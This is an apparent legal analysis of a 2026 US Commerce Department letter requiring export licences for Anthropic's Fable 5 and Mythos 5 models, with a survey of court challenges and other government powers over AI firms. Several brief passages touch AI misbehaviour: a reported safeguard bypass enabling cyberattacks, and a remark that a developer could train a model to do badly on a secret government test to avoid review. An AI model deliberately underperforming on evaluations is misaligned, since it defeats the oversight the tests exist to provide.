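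The argument hardly works for Mythos 5, which went to a few selected partners whose names Anthropic knew. It also does little to explain why a French engineer at Anthropic should need a licence when her American colleague did not. If the risk that some foreigner might pass a product to Chinese military intelligence justifies restricting all foreigners, then neither the country list nor the word "specific" limits anything. Mayer Brown calls the use of these grounds for a worldwide requirement "without precedent".

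A licence would also have been hard to get. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, which makes sense when the likely recipient is the GRU. Under Anthropic's letter, the same presumption would have applied to a licence for a British hospital.

Section 744.22 could probably support a narrower letter about particular recipients or routes of diversion, if access to a model counts as an export at all. Lutnick's letter of June 26 was closer to that kind of letter. Axios reports that by then Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", before releasing Mythos 5 to named organisations.

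### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order on July 14 at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget, the AI Arms Race, and the ICTS Office* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about the report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and named CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

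Kessler also said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but BIS does not "necessarily" consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter.

Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company that it needs a licence without consulting any other department. But that rule covers only military intelligence. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817, the government must use an interagency process to identify emerging technologies, which is separate from the review of licence applications, and the statute makes no exception for letters. If Commerce skipped that process, section 4817(b)(1) probably does not support the licence requirement, and only section 744.22 remains as a basis for it.

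The reference to CAISI also raises a factual problem, because Kessler did not say what CAISI had concluded before June 12. Without that, nobody outside the government can tell whether its evaluation supported the letter. Anthropic says CAISI thought highly of the safeguards, but CAISI could still have judged the remaining risk too high, since a model that can break into networks may be dangerous even with good safeguards.

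The more general argument for the letter is that it allowed the government to act quickly. Fable 5 was already on sale, and officials believed that its safeguards had a serious flaw. David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and if he was right, every day of public debate would have given foreign intelligence services another day to use it. A letter can also be withdrawn quickly, as this one was after 18 days. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, called the legal framework "facially plausible". But his article came out on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he could not assess Commerce's use of a rule about military intelligence.

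Phillips-Robins gave the critics' best reply, writing that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" or to punish companies that the White House considers irresponsible. The government objected to a weakness in a product's safeguards but used a rule about foreign spies. Almost any powerful software could help a foreign military intelligence service, and almost any online service could have a customer with a false name. If those possibilities are enough for a worldwide licence requirement, Commerce can take a product off the market by letter whenever it distrusts the developer, without following the process in section 4817 or publishing a standard that the developer could have met. Urgency is a good reason to restrict the recipients who pose the danger, but it does not add countries to the list in section 744.22.

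Kessler's testimony gave this worry some support. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary early-testing programme in the President's June executive order. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was describing export controls as a way to enforce a programme that is supposed to be voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone.

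### A published rule or a temporary classification

Commerce could have published a rule instead, and this need not have been slow. BIS often issues interim final rules, which can take effect before the public has commented. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Implements Export Controls on Critical Tech to Protect National Security* describes one that placed worldwide controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. Commerce would have had to specify which abilities or technical features a similar rule for AI models covered, and the rule would have applied to Anthropic's competitors as well.

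If officials needed more time to work out a permanent standard, they could have used the temporary classification 0Y521. BIS created it in 2012 for items that are not on the Commerce Control List but that BIS wants to control, either because they give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. The "Y" is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so software is classified as 0D521 and technology as 0E521. Commerce needs the agreement of Defense and State to add an item. While the item has this temporary classification, the government works on a longer-term control, seeks agreement with other countries, or decides that the item doesn't need to be listed.

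BIS has already used the category for AI software. In January 2020, it added certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar geographic data (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). It later described this software as "an emerging technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, so a nearly worldwide restriction on AI software was not new in 2026. But BIS published the earlier restriction with a technical description that any company could read, and it reviewed applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software* notes. BIS extended the control more than once, the last time to January 2023.

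Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521 as an option for advanced models once the government has identified the technical features that concern it. BIS might have been able to use it even sooner. A note in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which reproduces the table of 0Y521 items, allows BIS to describe an item by its model number, so it could perhaps have listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name while it worked on a general standard. The Defense Department would have had to agree, but this would hardly have delayed the listing, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restrictions on Anthropic.

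The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) bars a company from challenging the classification through BIS's ordinary appeals process, although BIS encourages comments. The classification also would not have settled whether a foreign customer who types a question into Claude receives an export. But each classification has an expiry date, after which the item falls back into EAR99 unless BIS reclassifies it or publishes an extension. Anthropic's letter had no expiry date and would have stayed in force until Lutnick decided otherwise.

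## Can the company or its customers challenge such an order in court?

Anthropic could have sued over the June 12 letter, and one of its customers did. But ECRA removes the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency, and the remaining ones are hard to win on.

Companies normally challenge agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law. But ECRA, the export-control statute, exempts "the functions exercised" under it from the APA's provisions on judicial review and rulemaking (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). One of the two exceptions concerns civil penalties, so a company could ignore a letter it thought unlawful and make its case when Commerce tried to fine it, but it would also risk criminal prosecution. Even Moloney (2025), who wants to safeguard BIS's authority, writes that its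 Entity List decisions often lack transparency and face only limited judicial review.

### Claims that Commerce exceeded its powers

A court can still consider whether an agency acted "ultra vires", or beyond the powers Congress gave it. *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, shows that this is unlikely to help much. Commerce had put a Xinjiang spinning mill on the Entity List for using forced labour, which the company denied. The company argued that ECRA allows listings only for threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, because the passage about the list refers to a policy that does not mention human rights.

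The judges did not have to decide whether this was the best reading of the statute. A plaintiff with an ultra vires claim must show that Congress has not expressly ruled out such review and that there is no other way to obtain it. The plaintiff must also show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The judges repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. They found no such prohibition here. ECRA also lets the Commerce Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the Act and not otherwise prohibited by law, and they thought that listing human-rights abusers fell comfortably within this power.

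The same court had already ruled against an American company that month. FedEx had challenged Commerce's power to penalise it for unknowingly helping customers break export rules. The D.C. Circuit (2022) upheld Commerce's interpretation of ECRA, partly out of deference to the executive branch on national security.

Under this standard, several good objections to the June 12 letter look much weaker. One is that section 744.22 cannot justify a worldwide requirement because it concerns military intelligence in certain countries. That section is a regulation, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that a court can hear an ultra vires claim that an agency breached its own regulations. Objections based on BIS's opinions on cloud computing look weaker still, since those opinions are not even regulations. A company could still argue that hosted access is not an export under ECRA itself, but it would have to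 show that Commerce's reading was patently wrong, not just worse than the alternative.

The lack of an interagency process is a more promising objection, because Congress required one in section 4817. But the section requires Commerce to control technologies identified through that process, and does not expressly forbid it to control others. The government could also rely on the catch-all power that was decisive in the Changji case.

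The rule that Commerce may not use section 4817 to control "informational materials" comes closest to what the court requires, because it is a statutory prohibition. A plaintiff would still have to persuade a judge that an AI model or its answers are informational materials. Even then, the government might stop relying on section 4817 and defend the letter under section 744.22 alone.

### The encryption dispute

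The APA exemption does not prevent constitutional claims. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) described them as about the only way a would-be exporter could get into court. The closest precedent is a dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because foreign armies, terrorists and other intelligence targets could use it to hide their communications.

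Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, as an academic paper, as source code, and as a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export it in any of these forms. In December 1996, President Clinton moved control over exports of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept most of the restrictions. Under its rules, posting encryption source code on the internet was an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. An author generally needed a licence to send the code anywhere except Canada, but could send the same code abroad in a printed book without one.

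Bernstein sued and won in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The judges rejected the government's argument that code is different because it can control a computer, saying that "even one drop" of this kind of function could not remove the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

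They treated the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which courts view with particular suspicion. Such a scheme needs a short, fixed time limit and quick access to a court, and the government itself must go to court and prove that it may suppress the speech. Commerce's rules did not meet these conditions. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but there was no deadline after a referral, and applicants could not challenge a denial in court.

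*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a second Ninth Circuit order, withdrew the ruling on September 30, less than five months after it was issued, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before any rehearing, Commerce relaxed the rules so that people could generally post publicly available source code without a licence if they notified the government. The larger panel never ruled. Lawyers can still cite the withdrawn ruling for its reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

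A second decision, the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), survived. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In July 1997, Commerce told him that he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper but would need a licence for an electronic version containing the restricted programs. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

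Junger's victory was narrower than Bernstein's. The Sixth Circuit said that a court should consider what code does when deciding how far the government can regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would still have to show that the harm it cited was real and that its rules would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back for reconsideration under the relaxed rules without deciding whether the original controls were constitutional.

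### Are weights or answers speech?

Both courts emphasised that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way, so weights are more like object code. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study them has a better claim, but published weights are already outside the EAR. According to Harvard Law Review, the exclusion for published material reflects First Amendment values. Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells the use of them, so it could hardly argue that a ban on exporting them stopped it from publishing its ideas.

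Free-speech arguments fit hosted access better, because users send and receive text that people can read, including source code. The June 12 letter was broader than the encryption rules in one respect, because on Commerce's reading Anthropic needed a licence before a foreign person could get an answer from either model on any subject. If a court treated this as a prior restraint, the letter would probably fail, because it applied "until further notice" and Anthropic, not the government, had to apply for permission.

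But a court would first have to decide whose speech the letter restricted. Bernstein and Junger wrote their own programs. Anthropic shapes how a model answers but does not write or approve each answer, and the model has no constitutional rights. Users may have a better claim, based on their right to receive information. However, US courts generally do not extend constitutional rights to foreigners abroad, and the letter let Americans keep using both models.

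The government would presumably argue that it was restricting the ability to break into computer networks, not the expression of ideas. This argument is serious under the Junger standard, especially for code that works as a weapon as soon as someone runs it. The government would still need evidence that the letter reduced the danger. If Anthropic is right that less capable models could produce the same results, the letter restricted a lot of harmless text for little gain in security. An order to block foreign users' requests for working exploits would be much easier to defend.

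### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, sued the government on June 23. Its drafting and case-management software for lawyers depended on Anthropic's models. Legion is American, but its development team includes Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). They would have lost access even if Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans. Legion asked the federal district court in Washington to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block its enforcement during the case.

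Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. It also said that all frontier models can review code for vulnerabilities, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. The June 12 letter did not cite IEEPA, but that law is the source of the protection for informational materials, which Legion invoked in its complaint, according to Harvard Law Review.

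ECRA's exemption was an obvious obstacle to the APA claim. Legion could argue that the exemption covers only functions exercised "under" ECRA, and so does not protect an order that ECRA never authorised. Accepting that argument would nearly abolish the exemption, since almost everyone who challenges an export decision says the agency had no authority for it. When the Xinjiang mill made that kind of claim, the D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind the court where Legion sued, had required the mill to meet the stricter ultra vires standard.

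Legion probably had standing, the right to bring the case, while the models were offline. A plaintiff needs an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Legion had a contract to use Fable 5, and it said in its complaint that each day of the ban "sidelines its engineers" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*). A court could have remedied this by vacating the order, because Anthropic objected to the shutdown and would presumably have restored access.

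Causation was harder to show, because the government had sent its order to Anthropic rather than to Legion. Legion said that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied only under threat of enforcement. The government could answer that the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Legion's American staff. It could not say this about the developers in Canada, so they mattered to the case even if they were a small part of the company.

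Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, leaving the court nothing to vacate. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot when they can no longer give the plaintiff any useful relief. A claim for money might have kept the case from becoming moot, but press reports of the complaint don't mention one.

Legion could still have argued that a defendant should not escape a ruling by voluntarily stopping conduct it remains free to resume. Commerce had explicitly reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Courts also sometimes hear disputes that end too quickly for a normal lawsuit, and this one lasted 18 days. To use that exception, however, Legion would have had to show that the same thing was reasonably likely to happen to it again, not just to another developer's customer. Reporters covered the filing but do not seem to have reported how the case ended.

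### An order without stated reasons

Anthropic could also have made a due-process claim. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law, which usually includes notice of the reasons and a chance to respond. The letter, which Rozenshtein called "standardless", mentioned military-intelligence users but gave no facts about them, so Anthropic could not rebut the government's evidence. It also did not specify what change would be enough to get the models back.

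The government could reply that officials had discussed the guardrail bypass with Dario Amodei before they sent the letter. But the letter gave a different concern, which weakens that reply. Commerce could have met much of the objection by publishing guidance on the nature of the threat and the steps needed to deal with it, as Just Security urged.

Congress requires more explanation when the Pentagon lists Chinese military companies. According to a D.C. Circuit opinion (2026), 2024 amendments to the listing law require the Pentagon to give a justification for each company on the unclassified part of the list and provide for judicial review of decisions based on classified information. A Chinese company on that list therefore has a clearer right to an explanation than an American company that receives an is-informed letter.

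The government can also point to the Supreme Court's 1904 statement that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, which makes it harder to treat lost exports as lost property. This argument is stronger for sales to Seoul than for Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco. In a real emergency, the government can also act first and hear objections later. That might justify the lack of a hearing on June 12, but it is a poor reason to withhold one indefinitely.

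The mill in Xinjiang also made a due-process claim, but the appeal did not decide it. The government's broadest reply to such challenges is that judges should defer to the executive branch on national security, because they know less about foreign threats and because a full explanation could expose intelligence sources. Courts do not always defer, as Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a California judge rejected the government's security rationale. A divided appeals panel in Washington accepted it a month later, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

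A due-process claim would probably have been stronger than an ultra vires claim, but the likely remedy is modest. A judge who found the procedure unfair could order Commerce to explain itself and listen to Anthropic's answer, after which Commerce could still keep the licence requirement.

### Why Anthropic negotiated

Anthropic was willing to sue the government over the Pentagon's measures but did not sue over the export order. Time was probably one reason, since a lawsuit can be slow and Commerce could restore access with a single letter. The owners of the Xinjiang mill sued in 2021, failed to get a preliminary injunction that November, and lost their appeal in July 2022. An American company with two products offline might have got a hearing much sooner, but even a few weeks is a long time in a market where competitors release new models every month or two.

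Winning might not have settled the matter either, because Commerce could have replaced a legally flawed letter with a better-drafted one or used a temporary classification. Anthropic would then have been fighting the agency that controls its licences, including any it needs for foreign employees to work on restricted technology. In Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit quoted a 1996 National Research Council study in which encryption vendors described themselves as "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators" and said this gave them a considerable incentive not to complain in public. When The Next Web asked Anthropic about Legion's lawsuit, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership".

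Negotiation also had a reasonable chance of success, because the government had its own reasons to end the ban. Rozenshtein observed that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Anthropic got its models back but had to make commitments in return, and Commerce kept its claim to control hosted access without defending it in court.

Customers such as Legion are more likely than developers to bring a test case, because most of them never apply for an export licence and so have less to fear from BIS. But the developer and the agency can settle the dispute without the customer, which then has a working product again and probably no longer has a case.

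## What other powers do governments have over their own AI companies?

The US government can pressure an AI company without requiring an export licence. It can ask the company to cooperate voluntarily, stop buying its products, demand that it supply the military, or object to its shareholders. Congress wrote most of these powers for other purposes, and few of them could stop an American developer from serving a customer in Seoul.

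### Informal requests

Officials don't need a statute to ask a company to drop a customer, as the White House did with SK Telecom. The company can lawfully refuse, but it may comply because the same government buys its products, decides its licence applications and can turn to harsher measures.

An informal request is quick, and officials do not have to show any evidence. The customer is worse off than under a formal order, because there is no order to challenge. The developer also takes a risk, because if it breaks a contract to comply, it may not be able to argue that the law forced it to.

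The main legal limit is the First Amendment. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with a gun-rights group. The Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. A foreign carrier that wanted an AI model to check its software would struggle to use that rule.

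### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order on AI and cybersecurity, the day Anthropic announced the expansion of Project Glasswing. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the test is classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

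Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The developer can also work with officials to choose the partners who get early access. Choosing partners this way might have prevented the dispute over SK Telecom, but the framework did not exist yet, as the agencies had until early August to design it.

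The order does not compel developers to do anything. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press notes that both the draft and the final text ruled this out. Ten days after the order, Commerce imposed its licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that critics called this a de facto licensing system.

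The two measures are legally compatible. The order's ban on licensing limits only what agencies may do under the section that contains it, and another clause preserves their powers under existing law. Anthropic could complain that Commerce's letter contradicted the policy of voluntary review, but it could not have sued the government for breaching the order, because the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court.

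### OpenAI's limited release and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a limited release of its next generation of models. It had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, was at first offering them only to a few trusted partners, whom it had identified to officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown, which quotes the announcement without naming the company. OpenAI expected to release the models more widely within weeks, while working with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

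OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore both supplying advanced models to selected partners that the government knew about, Anthropic under a licence requirement and OpenAI in response to a request. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic take two products offline and could guess what a refusal might lead to. A staged release also let OpenAI keep serving its chosen partners and avoid withdrawing a product that customers had already started using.

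The White House said on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that there were no plans to publish it.

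The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication in September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

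It makes sense to keep some of the test secret, because the questions might help attackers, and a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. These reasons hardly apply to the procedure, such as how long a review takes or how officials approve partners, which a small developer needs to know to decide whether to take part. The order requires safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, but outsiders cannot judge whether the framework provides them.

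### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the broadest alternative to export licensing. After declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the President can use it to block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Most US sanctions are based on this power. Presidents also used IEEPA to keep the EAR in force for most of the time between 1994 and 2018, when the older export statute had lapsed.

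A President could probably use IEEPA to bar Americans from dealing with a named foreign company, including by selling it access to an AI model. Unlike BIS, the President would not have to show that hosted access is an export, because a paid account is a transaction either way. In January 2024, Commerce relied on IEEPA to propose that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain training runs of large AI models.

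Congress barred the President from using these powers to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. TikTok relied on this exception in 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to ban the Chinese-owned video app under IEEPA. A federal judge in Washington blocked the ban that December, finding that it probably exceeded the President's authority because it would indirectly restrict the exchange of users' videos and messages.

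An AI developer could make a similar argument, since a chatbot's answers are mostly text. But in its sanctions regulations, the Treasury has long interpreted the exclusion as protecting only material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction, such as a book, and not a report that a foreign client commissions. On that reading, most of an AI model's answers are unprotected because the model generates them on request. The statute also leaves some export-controlled material unprotected. A court might reject the Treasury's reading, which appears nowhere in the statute, but a developer could not rely on that happening.

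### Rules on foreign technology in American systems

Commerce also has a power, based on IEEPA, over the supply chain for information and communications technology. A May 2019 order by President Trump lets the department block transactions involving technology from companies that are owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a "foreign adversary". The list of adversaries includes China and Russia but not South Korea. The department can prohibit a transaction, or allow it on conditions, only if it finds an undue or unacceptable risk, for example of sabotage. In June 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

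These rules protect American users from foreign technology. They could stop Anthropic from installing a Chinese supplier's equipment in an American data centre, but they are poorly suited to cases where a foreign company receives American technology. Even if officials had shown that SK Telecom was under Chinese direction, the rules would mainly have covered what the carrier supplied to Americans.

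### The Defense Production Act

Export controls restrict whom a company can supply, but the Defense Production Act can force a company to supply the government. This Korean War law, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the President require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to fulfil them before its other orders. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might use the Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the company's restrictions on their use, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

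It is unclear whether the Act goes that far. It can require a supplier to fill the Pentagon's orders first, but the regulations let the supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale or wants something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage restrictions were such terms, and that a model without them was a different product. The government would have replied that a company cannot use its terms to defeat a law about national defence. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide.

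The government can also use the Act to restrict exports. The Act allows the President to allocate materials, services and facilities, and in April 2020 the government used this power to keep certain masks and medical gloves in the country during the pandemic. To control distribution in the civilian market, however, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Computing capacity might be scarce enough, but the fear that a foreign customer will misuse a model would not justify using this power, because it does not involve a shortage.

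### Foreign-investment review

SK Telecom is a shareholder in Anthropic as well as a customer. In August 2023 it announced a $100 million investment and a plan for the two companies to develop a language model for telecoms operators. The shareholding gives the government another possible way to intervene, through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury chairs.

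CFIUS can review a transaction that gives a foreign person control of an American business. Since 2018, it has also been able to review some smaller investments in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review these smaller investments only if the investor gains more than a financial stake, such as a board seat, involvement in important decisions or access to nonpublic technical information. CFIUS can then impose conditions, such as barring the investor's engineers from certain research. The President can prohibit the transaction or order the investor to sell its shares.

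A stake the size of SK Telecom's would not give an investor control of Anthropic, so the committee's authority would depend on the rights attached to the shares and on what kind of business Anthropic is. "Critical technology" includes many items on the Commerce Control List and any emerging technology that the government has identified under section 4817. An AI model classified as EAR99 is not critical technology, although Anthropic's other technology or its users' data might still give the committee authority. If the government formally identified frontier models as an emerging technology, it would strengthen its powers over foreign shareholders as well as foreign customers.

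CFIUS addresses risks from investments. If SK Telecom sold its shares, it would still have its account, and CFIUS has no authority over a customer that owns no shares. Investors also have some procedural protection. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company forced to give up four American wind-farm companies should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to respond. Anthropic did not get this level of protection before the June 12 letter.

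### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its usage restrictions but kept two, which prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. Pentagon officials said that private companies could not dictate how the government used technology in war (Allyn, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*).

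On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it did not, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On March 4, Anthropic received two designation letters, each based on a different statute, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

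The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert those systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Its definition of the risk covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Challenges under this statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

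On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider bans. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another supplier (Lin, 2026). The government appealed, but the Ninth Circuit agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled (MLex, 2026). On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly (Reddy, Talati and Andrews, 2026).

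Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and gone beyond the statute. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, in which an official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government also conceded procedural errors. On March 4, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about their contract talks to say that "we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

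The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for any changes to Claude were irrelevant. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses that the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as aimed at people who subvert a system through deception, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in contract negotiations.

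Henderson's reading seems better. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and words in such a list normally share a meaning. On the majority's reading, a supplier that openly insists on a contractual limit can become a security risk for that reason alone. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar criticism. The majority's best point is the practical one that the Pentagon cannot easily inspect how a model will behave, and a developer that objects to certain uses could train the next version to refuse them. But the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it, and it can buy from someone else.

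Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks Hegseth's broader ban on commercial dealings. She also left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360 reported. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

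Neither designation restricts exports, because both statutes concern what the government and its contractors buy. A Korean hospital or a French bank could keep using Claude throughout the dispute. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings came closest to affecting foreign customers, because it would have forced a foreign firm that supplied the US military to choose between the military and Anthropic. The ban would not have applied to foreign firms without military business, whatever their ties to China.

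### China and the sale of Manus

China has used its powers over technology to stop the sale of an AI company. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as research and coding, has Chinese founders and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced that December that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with its rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment.

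Chinese law classifies technology as free to export, restricted or prohibited. A company needs a licence to transfer restricted technology abroad, whether through a sale, an investment or technical cooperation. It must get preliminary approval before it begins substantial negotiations, and apply for the licence after it signs the contract. In August 2020, as the United States was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added several AI technologies to the restricted list, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis.

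China's technology-export rules could still apply to Manus after it moved to Singapore. If its engineers had developed restricted technology in China, taking it to Singapore could itself have been an export, even before Meta made an offer. The Chinese government opened an inquiry under these rules but used investment review to end the deal. In April, China's office for reviewing the security of foreign investment, part of the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. Officials in Washington might similarly combine BIS export controls with a CFIUS review.

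### South Korea's national core technologies

South Korea restricts exports of "national core technologies", a published list of technologies it considers especially important to its security and economy. A company that developed a listed technology with government research funding needs the industry minister's approval to export it. A company that used its own money must notify the minister beforehand, but the minister can stop the export if it could seriously harm national security. Similar rules apply when a foreign buyer wants to acquire a company that holds such technology.

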